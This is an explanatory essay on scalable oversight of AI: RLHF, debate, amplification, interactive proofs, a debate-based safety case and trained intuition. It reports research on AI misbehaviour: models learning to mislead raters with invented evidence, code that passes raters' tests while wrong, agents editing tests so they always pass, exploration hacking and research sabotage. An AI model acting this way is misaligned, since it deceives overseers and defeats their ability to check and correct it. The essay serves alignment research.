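# Argument, intuition and recursion in AI alignment: how an assisted human might check reasoning they could not reproduce

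## The problem of judging work one could not have done

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research concerned with how people can supervise AI systems whose work they could not have done themselves. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, illustrated the difficulty in a 2018 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. In his example, an AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and wait to see whether it turns out well, or they can refuse because they do not understand it and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them.

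Refusing to rely on work one cannot judge may well be the cautious choice in a single case. As a general policy, though, it means losing ground to competitors who move faster because they don't insist on understanding everything. Christiano called this competition, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem at all. He also expected such problems to appear well before AI matches people across the board, because a system can understand one domain far better than any person while lagging behind people in many others.

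The supervisors would like a way to judge the design itself. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) sets the standard that an oversight method must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed, and must take much less effort than doing the work.

### Approval as a training signal

People's verdicts on AI work matter during training as well as after it. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer collects human ratings of a model's outputs. Asking a person to rate every output would cost too much, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. The developer then adjusts the original model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. Some developers let another AI model supply the ratings, though *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes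 machine ratings as brittle and human ones as expensive.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse. $R^*$ is whether the output is correct, $R^{\text{human}}$ is the verdict of a person with limited time, and $R^{\text{train}}$ is the automatic substitute for that verdict. Developers want $R^*$, can measure $R^{\text{human}}$ only occasionally, and optimise $R^{\text{train}}$. This works as long as the three rise and fall together.

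Systematic errors by human judges are a bigger problem for the method than random ones, which average out over many verdicts. For that reason, Christiano was untroubled by a judge who errs at random 40% of the time. But if raters consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, every round of training pushes the model further towards confidence. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in raters. Its example of a rater who lacks the necessary expertise is someone who has to judge code but cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

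People ordinarily infer that what looks convincing is probably true. As *Phantom Evidence* (2026) points out, that inference holds only while looking convincing and being true are correlated, and a training objective that rewards plausibility does not guarantee that they will stay correlated.

Wen and colleagues measured how much human approval of a model's answers can diverge from their correctness. They had 35 people judge answers to questions about passages several thousand words long, with three minutes per question, and ten engineering and computer science students judge programs, with ten minutes each and the chance to run their own tests. Each group saw outputs from a model before and after RLHF. After training, approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF,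 people in one of the reading set-ups accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it. In programming, the same rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. After training, the reading model supported wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the raters' own tests while still being wrong.

The models were small and are now old. The programming reward was a proxy for raters' approval. A program earned it by passing the two simplest available tests, because raters in a pilot had mostly written two or three simple tests of their own. The raters also lacked time more than ability, since other readers with no time limit had supplied the correct answers. The experiment therefore uses a time limit to imitate a gap in competence. That seems fair, but a rater who could never have found the answer might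 do worse, or might at least be more suspicious.

A more recent experiment suggests that people do not easily become suspicious. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it passed the visible checks but broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. When the checks failed openly, participants readily saw that something was wrong.

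Nobody had trained this agent to fool anyone. The experimenters chose the defects, and each task called for a single function that many of the participants could probably have written unaided. (Self-described advanced programmers caught 57.1% of the silent defects and beginners caught 16.7%, though both groups were tiny.) People therefore miss errors in work within their reach even without RLHF, which adds training pressure that selects for the errors they miss.

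### Proof, experiment and judgement

Some training signals need not depend on a person's opinion. In his essay *argument intuition and recursion*, Christiano sorts questions by what can settle them. Formal argument can settle clean mathematical questions, and experiments can settle empirical ones. Neither can settle questions such as which policy to adopt or what the world will look like in twenty years. A government can try a steel tariff, but it cannot rerun the same decade without one, and a forecaster has to wait twenty years to check a twenty-year forecast. On such questions people have to use judgement, informed by whatever partial proofs and data they can get.

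In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) credit a good part of the recent progress in AI to training on rewards that a computer can verify, such as numerical answers, formal proofs and automated tests for code. They expect this kind of training to get harder as tasks get broader. Their example is an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science, which involves many decisions with several plausible options each, and some requirements that nobody writes down. For instance, the agent should not compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then build the paper around the most surprising one. No automatic test covers all of this, and even an expert would struggle to judge the finished paper directly. This is a fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criteria of success and competent experts may disagree about the result.

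Most real work mixes the three. In the social science project, a computer can rerun the code and a statistician can prove that an estimator has its claimed properties, but someone still has to judge whether the data suit the question. For the accelerator, an experiment would settle whether the design works, but the experiment consists of building it, so the evidence arrives only after the decision to build.

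One could still train on outcomes, rewarding whatever produces a good measured result without asking why. Christiano gives the example of an AI that runs a company and is rewarded for high profit. He sees serious safety concerns in this and would rather reward a decision because people understand that it is good. A small-scale version of the problem already appears in coding, where Li and colleagues note that AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments often cheat, for example by editing the tests so that they always pass.

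### When checking is easier than producing

People can hope to supervise work better than their own because they can often check what they could not produce. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8051 takes twenty-three attempts if one tries the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), but checking the answer, 83 times 97, takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, observes that when the factors are two primes of a thousand digits each, finding them is practically impossible, while checking them takes a split second. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives Sudoku as an everyday example.

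A person who checks the factors by multiplying them does not need to know how anyone found them. The check is just as conclusive whether they came from a new algorithm, a lucky guess or a dishonest source. If the accelerator design came with something equally easy to check, it would not matter that the checker could not understand the physics.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to describe how far people can judge work they could not have done. Tasks that a person can demonstrate resemble the class P, the problems that a computer can solve quickly. Tasks that a person cannot perform but can judge on sight, such as making an oddly built simulated robot do a backflip, resemble NP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If $H(q,x)$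 is a quick check of a proposed solution $x$ to a question $q$, then a question in NP asks whether some $x$ passes $H(q,x)$. The AI has to find $x$, and the person only runs the check.

Past that point the advantage is no longer guaranteed. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the board game Go. When AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person, shows its chosen move, neither a novice nor anyone else much weaker than AlphaZero can tell whether the move is good. The claim "this is the best move" is about every reply the opponent might make, every answer to each reply, and so on to the end of the game, and the move alone gives no evidence about any of that. Similarly, "this program has no defect" is a claim about every possible input, and a few passed tests check only a few of those inputs, which may help explain why silent defects are so easy to miss.

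Checking work sometimes takes longer than producing it. Anyone can write a page of confident false claims in a few minutes, and a careful reader may need days to trace them all. Another problem with fuzzy tasks is that the check itself, the $H$ in the formula, is a person's opinion.

### Getting help with the judgement

Proposals for scalable oversight are meant to widen the range of things a person can check by having AI systems do part of the checking. AISI describes their common idea as reducing harder problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably.

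An *argument* is reasoning set out in explicit steps that someone else can inspect one by one. *Intuition* is a judgement that a person or a trained model reaches without being able to state all the reasons for it. For example, an economist who has worked through hundreds of simple market models uses intuition when she guesses roughly what a tariff will do without calculating.

*Decomposition* replaces a question with sub-questions whose answers determine its answer. Beth Barnes, who ran human experiments on these methods at OpenAI, explained it to the podcast host Daniel Filan using the question of where to go on holiday. That question splits into questions about which climates the traveller likes, what the flights cost and whether the passport is ready. Each of these may split again, forming a tree. A *leaf question*, at the bottom of the tree, is one that a person answers directly by their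 own judgement, such as whether they would mind a week of rain.

*Amplification* is the process of answering a question by splitting it among a person and copies of an AI assistant, which may themselves use assistants. An *amplified human* is a person who answers questions this way. In Christiano's scheme, the assistants are copies of the AI being trained, so the overseer grows more capable as the AI does. He compares this to twenty people overseeing one person who is very slightly cleverer than any of them.

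*Debate* is a game in which AI systems argue over an answer and a *judge* decides which one wins and is rewarded. The judge is a person or sometimes a weaker AI model. In *consultancy*, one AI argues for one answer without an opponent. Researchers compare debate with consultancy to find out how much of any improvement comes from having an opponent and how much from hearing an expert talk.

In 2018, Christiano was unsure whether any of this could work across a very wide gap in expertise. He imagined an intelligent, well-practised judge who knows no calculus and has to decide between two quantum physicists arguing about the results of a particle accelerator experiment. The judge will not gain a usable understanding of quantum mechanics during the debate, but still has to reach the right verdict. Christiano said he could imagine this working and found the prospect incredibly intimidating. He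 added that society does not have a good record of settling expert disputes before people who know far less than the experts.

Researchers who are optimistic about explicit argument think the judge can settle a dispute about something incomprehensible, because it can be narrowed step by step to a small question that the judge is competent to answer. In his essay, Christiano puts more weight on intuition, and treats working through arguments mainly as a way to train quick judgements that people can then apply to questions too large to unpack in full. Critics of decomposition reply that splitting up reasoning loses what made it good. Barnes partly concedes this, saying that debate is at best very inefficient at drawing out knowledge of the form "this rule of thumb has worked on everything I have seen".

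## The case for explicit argument: reducing a hard question to ones a person can answer

The optimistic view of explicit argument starts from the *factored cognition hypothesis*, the claim that people can solve difficult problems by combining many small contributions from individuals who never see the whole problem. *Factored Cognition*, Ought's introduction to a research project on this hypothesis, describes a thought experiment in which the reader has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question about an unfamiliar field of physics, which is too little time to learn the field. The reader can hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have fifteen minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive at once. If each copy can also delegate to 100 copies of its own, 10,101 people each work for a quarter of an hour. Together they do about 2,500 hours of work, more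 than most people do in a year, and the reader still has an answer within fifteen minutes.

*Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), which Christiano first posted in 2016, describes a version with no last layer. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this process HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH".

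Nobody could build HCH, but a developer could approximate it by training a model to predict what a person would say after consulting that same model. Christiano wrote that HCH was the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely. He hoped the approximations would be as capable as the underlying AI and still reflect that judgment, but said he did not know whether to expect either.

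Readers of the post asked how the consulting ever stops. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, so does every copy, and nobody does any work. It stops if Hugh answers what he can and passes on only questions smaller than his own. A commenter, Vaniver, gave the example of a mathematical conjecture. Hugh cannot prove it but sees that it would follow from lemmas A, B and C, so he asks about each one separately. The copy with lemma A asks about three smaller lemmas, and a copy further down sees a proof and writes it down. The copies then pass their proofs back up. Christiano conceded that if the questions never end, the definition no longer picks out a single set of answers, and some sets that satisfy it may be bad. Another commenter gave the example of an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer.

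That commenter also asked what a finite version could do with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day for each person to think. Christiano's rough guess was that it could get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass each other references to long documents, though he said it was hard to know and most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus. That is true, but under the hypothesis nobody in the tree has to become fluent. The tree has about 1.1 billion people, who together work for about three million years, and each handles only one small piece. It is much less clear whether they would think of the right questions to ask each other.

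In principle such a tree can carry out any algorithm, since each person can do one step and pass on the rest. If it fails on a problem, that is because nobody in it could find the steps. Anyone who doubts an answer it reaches can inspect the steps, each of which a person was willing to take.

### One path through the tree

Consulting a billion people about every question is impractical. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Barnes described debate as a different and fairly efficient way of using the same implicit tree of questions and sub-questions.

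In the game Irving and colleagues define, two AI agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The judge might be told, for example, to choose the agent who said the most useful true thing. One agent's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by covering up for the other. The game is played during training, and afterwards a user can ask an agent the question and take its opening answer.

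The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues regard that as an empirical question that has to be settled separately for each setting.

The paper's everyday example is again the choice of a holiday. Alice, one of the agents, suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may change with each statement, and the debate ends when one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge never hears about other considerations, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. If Alice had used her second turn to switch to Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska. This rule would be harsh in ordinary conversation, but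 in training it pushes Alice to open with her best answer.

Counting prime numbers shows the procedure more exactly, because every step has a right answer. Irving and colleagues use the number of primes up to some enormous limit, but with a limit of 64 one can follow the whole debate. There are 18 primes up to 64. Suppose Alice claims there are 19. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two figures have to add up to 19, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong figure, Alice splits that half in two, and they repeat the process.

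| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 64 | 19 | 11 + 8 | 18 |
| 33 to 64 | 8 | 4 + 4 | 7 |
| 49 to 64 | 4 | 2 + 2 | 3 |
| 49 to 56 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 |
| 49 to 52 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 |
| 51 to 52 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 |
| 51 | 1 | | 0 |

After six halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 51 is prime. The judge, who never sees the last column, divides 51 by 3, gets 17 and declares Bob the winner. The judge only had to add pairs of small numbers and answer one leaf question. If Alice had claimed 18 and split it truthfully, every half Bob could point to would have been correct, and he would have lost.

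A judge who tested one of the 64 numbers at random would catch this lie one time in 64. Bob catches it every time, because he knows where to look and finding it wins him the game. The reason 18 is correct still involves all 64 numbers. The judge checks only one, and can trust Alice's account of the other 63 only because someone with every incentive to find a mistake chose to challenge that one instead. The saving grows with the problem, since doubling the range adds only one round. A debate about the primes up to a billion takes thirty rounds.

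Debaters can also split a sequential argument in half by stating the conclusion of its first half. If they disagree about the state of a simulated physical system after a million steps, Alice gives its state after half a million, Bob says which half of the run is wrong, and they repeat this for about twenty rounds until they disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the simulation involves no chance. If every step includes random noise, Alice can choose noise that is plausible at each step but leads to an absurdly unlikely result, so Bob has no faulty step to point to.

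The same procedure is supposed to let a judge settle disputes they do not understand. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute down to one inference. They agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that its uniqueness follows from the points they agree on. Alice cannot then blame an earlier step, because she has already said that the lemma is the *first* mistake. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and they were unsure whether people are good at checking logic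 in words they don't understand.

### What a quick judge can settle

Irving and colleagues estimate the reach of debate by replacing the judge with a computer program $H$ that works in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, $H$ can settle the problems in P, and with one AI to propose solutions it can settle those in NP. A second AI brings in questions of the form

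$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y),$$

which asks whether there is some $x$ that holds up against every possible reply $y$. Alice looks for such an $x$, and Bob looks for a $y$ that defeats it. Each further exchange adds another pair of moves to the formula. If the number of moves may itself grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debaters allow the judge to settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

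Amplification has about the same theoretical reach as debate, because a tree of sub-questions of polynomial depth can also solve any problem in PSPACE. In practice, debate has the advantage that the person doesn't have to think of the sub-questions, and it can also be shorter. If the judge can compare any two holiday destinations, a debate can find the best of a thousand in two turns, because Bob wins if he can name a better one than Alice did. A tree that compares destinations in pairs needs about ten levels.

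The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, so the opponent finds any flaw in a claim, and that the judge never makes a mistake in running $H$. Debaters with realistic limits may both fail to find a flaw they know exists, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments. Training may also fail to produce good play. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both agents learn to be honest, lose the skill of exposing lies because there are none left to expose, and then lying wins for a while. They offer the complexity result only as an analogy, which suggests that the judge's weakness need not be what limits the system, at least in theory.

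The only formal experiment in "AI safety via debate" (2018) was tiny. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset after seeing only a few random pixels. Two agents saw the whole image, named different digits in advance and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels chosen in debate. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these games the dishonest agent had to stick to the false digit it had named. Without that rule, the honest agent won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

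Neither agent could misreport a pixel, and both chose their pixels by searching through possible games against the judge itself. The experiment therefore involved no language and no trained debaters, and it is mainly of historical interest. It does show how much depends on the commitment rule, which also stops Alice from changing her answer to Hawaii. Irving and colleagues also played an informal version with people, who argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog and could each reveal one pixel. They found lying extremely difficult. Revealing a pixel wins the game if the opponent has lied about it, so a debater who lets a claim about a pixel stand has in effect admitted that it is true.

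### How little the judge has to read

Polynomial time can still be far too long for a person. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how much of a debate the judge needs to look at. Debate Query Complexity is the smallest number of bits (ones and zeros) the judge must read from the question and transcript combined to be sure of reaching the right verdict. They proved that for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only on the order of $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the length of the question in bits.

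The proof uses a technique called cross-examination. Alice writes out her whole computation, and Bob either accepts it or names one step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge looks up that step and its two inputs and checks it. Each step is a single logic gate, such as one that should output 1 only if both inputs are 1. In a computation of a million steps, identifying the step takes about twenty bits, since $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million, and its two inputs and output take three more. The technique also works when the judge would need a long calculation to decide who won a debate. Alice can write out that calculation as well, and Bob can point to any mistake in it.

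Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 look-ups, however complex the problem. This is slightly optimistic. Twenty is the minimum for any problem in which every bit of the input can matter, because a judge who looks up fewer cannot take all of them into account. The upper limit in the proof depends on how long the judge's own calculation would have been. If that grows as the cube of the input's length, the limit is about 63 look-ups, which is still very few for a million-bit input.

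The theorem does not limit the length of the transcript, so Alice may have to write an enormous one. It also does not count the work of finding the faulty step, since the debaters again have unlimited computing power. Each look-up takes little effort because a logic gate means the same thing wherever it appears. In a debate in ordinary language, a step might be "this data set suits the question", and a judge who reads only that line may not be able to tell whether it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when debaters have limited computing power, when they cannot see how the judge works, or when the answer depends on human values. They did not test whether debates between real language models need as little reading. The verdict also depends on a single check, so a judge who misreads that step gets the answer wrong.

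### Accepting a claim only on the checks it has passed

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for human mistakes and drop the opponent. In their setting, a person questions a single language model, which has the same form as consultancy. They treat the conversation as an *interactive proof*, an idea from theoretical computer science in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who asks questions and checks the answers.

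In the running example, a language model has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser writes down every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker has overlapping sessions. The organiser then picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If a speaker called Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15, no output from the model can make that check pass. The organiser may also ask for explanations and use them to decide what to look at next, but not as grounds for accepting the schedule.

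Let $q$ be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, and let $c$ be a lower limit on the chance that the person does so. The check as actually carried out then passes a false claim with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

The evidence for the claim starts at 1, and every passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar q$. The person chooses $\delta$, the risk they will tolerate of accepting a false claim, and accepts the claim once the evidence reaches $1/\delta$. They reject it at the first failed check or when they run out of rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most $\delta$, whatever the model does.

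True claims have a weaker guarantee. Their chance of acceptance is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chances that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly. An extra check therefore helps to catch false claims but can also cause a true one to be rejected.

With 100 requirements, a risk of 5% and a person who performs each check correctly 90% of the time, passing one randomly drawn check multiplies the evidence by only about 1.009. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the organiser would need more than 300 such checks. Checking the whole list twice takes 200 and gives a better guarantee against a false claim, so there is little reason to draw requirements at random from a list this short. By contrast, an opponent who pointed to Lee's two sessions could have settled the matter with one check.

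The method works much better when each check would expose a large share of possible errors. To test whether a matrix $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$, one can multiply both sides of $AB = C$ by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. This takes much less arithmetic than multiplying $A$ by $B$, and it exposes a wrong product at least half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, five such checks limit the risk of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, which meets their 5% target. Multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort limits the risk only to 6.2%, because the person is more likely to make a mistake in the long calculation. These figures depend on assumptions about how taxing each task is. If direct multiplication were half as taxing as assumed, it would also meet the target.

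No people took part in the study, so nobody yet knows what values of $c$ are realistic. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another freely, without prescribed checks. On difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond, the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the first answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave and never changed, accepting 7 of the 47 wrong ones and 101 of the 151 right ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, it accepted 134 of 417 wrong answers and only 24 of 96 right ones. The difference between the two acceptance rates on the harder test may be chance, but Haiku's acceptance was clearly no longer a useful sign that an answer was right. That fits the rule of counting only checks with a known power to expose errors. However, such checks require a claim that is definitely true or false, so the guarantees don't cover contested judgements,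 and therefore exclude many fuzzy tasks.

### What a developer would have to show

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would need to establish before relying on debate. A *safety case* is a step-by-step argument, supported by evidence, that a system will be safe in a particular setting. In the paper's setting, an AI company uses an AI agent for its own research. The agent receives a question in a datacentre with no outside connection, works for perhaps twelve hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by producing false results. To prevent this, the developer trains it through debate to give correct answers.

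The developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has brought the agent close to optimal play in the debate game.
- An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- The fraction stays small while the agent is in use, because the developer keeps training it on debates about its work.
- The setting can tolerate that many errors, even if the agent places them as harmfully as it can.

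Buhl and colleagues do not think that anyone could make this argument strongly with current techniques, though they are hopeful about improving them.

For the first claim, the developer has to rule out *exploration hacking*, in which an agent avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. For example, Bob might know a good counterargument but never use it during training because he would rather people did not learn about it. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for detecting this but no reliable method, which they call a major gap.

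The second claim is hard to support because nobody can check the agent's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues therefore imagine a process, $M$, which writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges assess every path. $M$ is the full tree again, and running it would take far too much computation. The developer then has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as $M$, and that $M$'s answers are mostly true. Obfuscated arguments could undermine the first part, because both debaters might miss a flaw that the full tree would expose. Buhl and colleagues hope that a newer set of debate rules avoids this problem, provided that small changes in the probabilities fed into $M$ do not change its conclusion.

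$M$ can also go wrong by itself. The simulated judges must not share systematic errors, and Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest requirements to meet. They chose AI research partly because moral and emotional biases probably matter less there, but judges can still reason badly. A false conclusion could also get through if an argument uses a word in different senses in different branches, because a judge who sees only one leaf could not notice the change. Cross-examination can prevent this, but the newer rules do not include it.

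*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for AI alignment more broadly. In industries where failures kill people, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment safety cases mostly justify deployment after development has finished. The debate sketch does cover the period of use but concentrates on one hazard.

Even with perfect judges and perfect debaters, $M$ might not contain the reasons for a true answer. Buhl and colleagues note that people may know some truths only through rules of thumb learned from many examples. They think this is especially plausible in AI research, where a good researcher's sense of which project is worth pursuing may be hard to defend step by step.

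## The case for trained intuition: using arguments to improve quick judgement

A researcher's sense that a project is promising may come partly from arguments, even if she cannot defend it step by step. Christiano bases his 2018 essay, *argument intuition and recursion*, on this possibility. People can work through many partial arguments and notice where the results surprise them, until their quick judgements anticipate what a longer argument would conclude.

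### From simple models to quick judgements

Christiano gives the example of an economist who has solved so many simple models from a first-year course that she can guess what a steel tariff will do to employment. Her intuition is a fast approximation to those models. If she could observe thousands of real tariffs, she should train her intuition on those instead, and Christiano notes that economists often do have real data. Without such data, her intuition is still somewhat informative.

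It also lets her attempt arguments that would otherwise take too long. Her simple model might assume that workers who lose one job find another at once. She can list this and other doubtful assumptions, guess how dropping each one would change the result, and do the full calculation only where the change seems to matter. After many questions she learns to predict which assumptions a simple model's conclusion depends on. She can then build more robust models, design better experiments and train her intuition again on the results.

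Her conclusions all follow from the first-year assumptions, so anyone patient enough could reach them by writing out every step. Christiano says only that the written-out version grows geometrically with each round of training. Suppose, for illustration, that a first-round judgement summarises ten basic steps and each later judgement summarises ten judgements from the round before. A fourth-round judgement then summarises 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 basic steps, although she reaches it by combining only ten third-round judgements.

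The training does take work. If she practises on 200 cases in each round, with ten judgements per case, four rounds take 8,000 judgements. That is less work than writing out one fourth-round argument in full, and afterwards she can answer as many similar questions as she likes. Six rounds take 12,000 judgements, while writing out a single sixth-round argument would take a million steps.

Christiano says most of his intuitions about the future came from this process. For example, to judge how fast AI will improve once it nears human ability, he asks how much to infer from the difference between chimpanzees and humans, which leads him to ask how far evolution was selecting for the abilities that changed so abruptly. He answers such subquestions by intuition at first, then breaks down the ones that seem worth the time.

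When Christiano reaches an answer, he changes his belief about the question he started with. If the answer differs from what he would have guessed, he also adjusts the intuition behind the guess, which affects his views on many other questions. He thinks 99% of the important work happens in this second step, which simple accounts of reasoning leave out. A stored answer to "how fast will AI improve?" has little value because he rarely meets exactly the same question again, so he wants a cluster of intuitions he can use to answer a hundred variants of it.

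The adjustment can also be to how much one trusts other people's opinions. Christiano relies heavily on the opinions of two people, Carl and Holden, because their views have systematically predicted what he would think after exploring the arguments in more detail. He also has a rule of thumb against "fanaticism", meaning treating one consideration as unboundedly more important than another. He can't state the rule as a simple principle or give a general argument for it, but he has a sense of when it applies.

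None of these intuitions is independent evidence. Once he had explored the arguments in enough detail, he would learn nothing more from his earlier guess about where they lead. It also seems to follow that if two economists trained on the same textbook models and now share a hunch about tariffs, neither one's hunch confirms the other's.

### How a bias in the first round survives

Suppose the textbook models leave out retaliation by other countries, and that this makes the economist's first-round estimates 5% too high. The estimates also vary randomly, with a typical error of 20%. If every later judgement averages ten earlier ones with independent random errors, the random part shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$ each round, but the bias stays at 5%.

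| Round | Basic steps behind one judgement | Typical random error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 100 | 6.3% | 5% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 5% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.6% | 5% |

By the fourth round her judgements agree closely with one another, which could easily make her more confident, but they are all about 5% too high. Such errors matter more when an argument multiplies estimates instead of averaging them. The product of ten estimates that are each 5% too high is about 63% too high, because $1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$.

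She could find the mistake by adding retaliation to the model and solving it in full. But she uses intuition to choose which additions to solve in full, and she trained that intuition on models in which no country ever retaliated. If she guesses that retaliation hardly matters, she will leave it out. The argument's conclusion will then match her guess, and neither her belief nor her intuition will change.

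Christiano recommends unpacking arguments a long way where possible, instead of one step at a time, because he thinks a deeply unpacked argument improves both the answer and the intuition. Unpacking further presumably also makes her more likely to happen to notice an omission like this one.

### Alice, Bob and Judy

Another person may notice what she has left out. In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob disagree about a complicated question, and an observer, Judy, wants to know the truth. Alice and Bob may be able to trace their disagreement to its roots if they have similar intuitions but have considered different arguments or seen different evidence. But if their intuitions differ widely, they may disagree about an astronomical number of subquestions, of which they could settle only a tiny share.

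Christiano's procedure needs only a small part of the tree. Alice explains her view in terms of her answers to simpler subquestions. Where Bob disagrees, they check that they mean the same thing, exchange brief arguments and take each other's opinions into account. Then they pick their most significant remaining disagreement and repeat the process. They stop when they no longer disagree significantly about any part of the current claim. By then the claim may be simple enough for Judy to assess directly.

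So far they have followed one path down the tree, as in the debate game, where the judge would now declare a winner. Here, at least one of them has learned that they were wrong about a disputed claim, and both adjust their intuitions, including how far to trust each other on questions of that type. They then start again from the top. They can go quickly through the disagreements they have already explored, and at some point they take a different branch.

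Throughout the procedure, Alice and Bob predict what Judy will eventually believe. Christiano considers this the key to the procedure, because it gives them a definite prediction to get right or wrong, even on a question that no experiment will settle. Neither has to assume that the other is rational.

They can come to agree in two ways. One is *convergence*, in which each absorbs the other's intuitions. This may take as long as it took them to develop those intuitions, but that can still be exponentially less work than exploring the whole tree. The other is *mutual respect*, which requires only that they notice how well the average of their views performs. If Alice gives a probability $a$, Bob gives $b$ and Judy ends up at $J$, then

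$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-J\right)^2=\frac{(a-J)^2+(b-J)^2}{2}-\left(\frac{a-b}{2}\right)^2.$$

The left side, the squared error of the average, is smaller than the mean of Alice's and Bob's squared errors whenever they disagree, so the average beats at least one of them. Suppose Alice always says 90% and Bob always says 30%, and Judy settles on Alice's figure half the time and Bob's the other half. Alice and Bob each have a mean squared error of 0.18, while someone who always said 60% would have 0.09. Each would do better by moving towards the other's figure, even without seeing what the other is getting right. If they refuse, Judy can use their records to decide how much weight to give each opinion.

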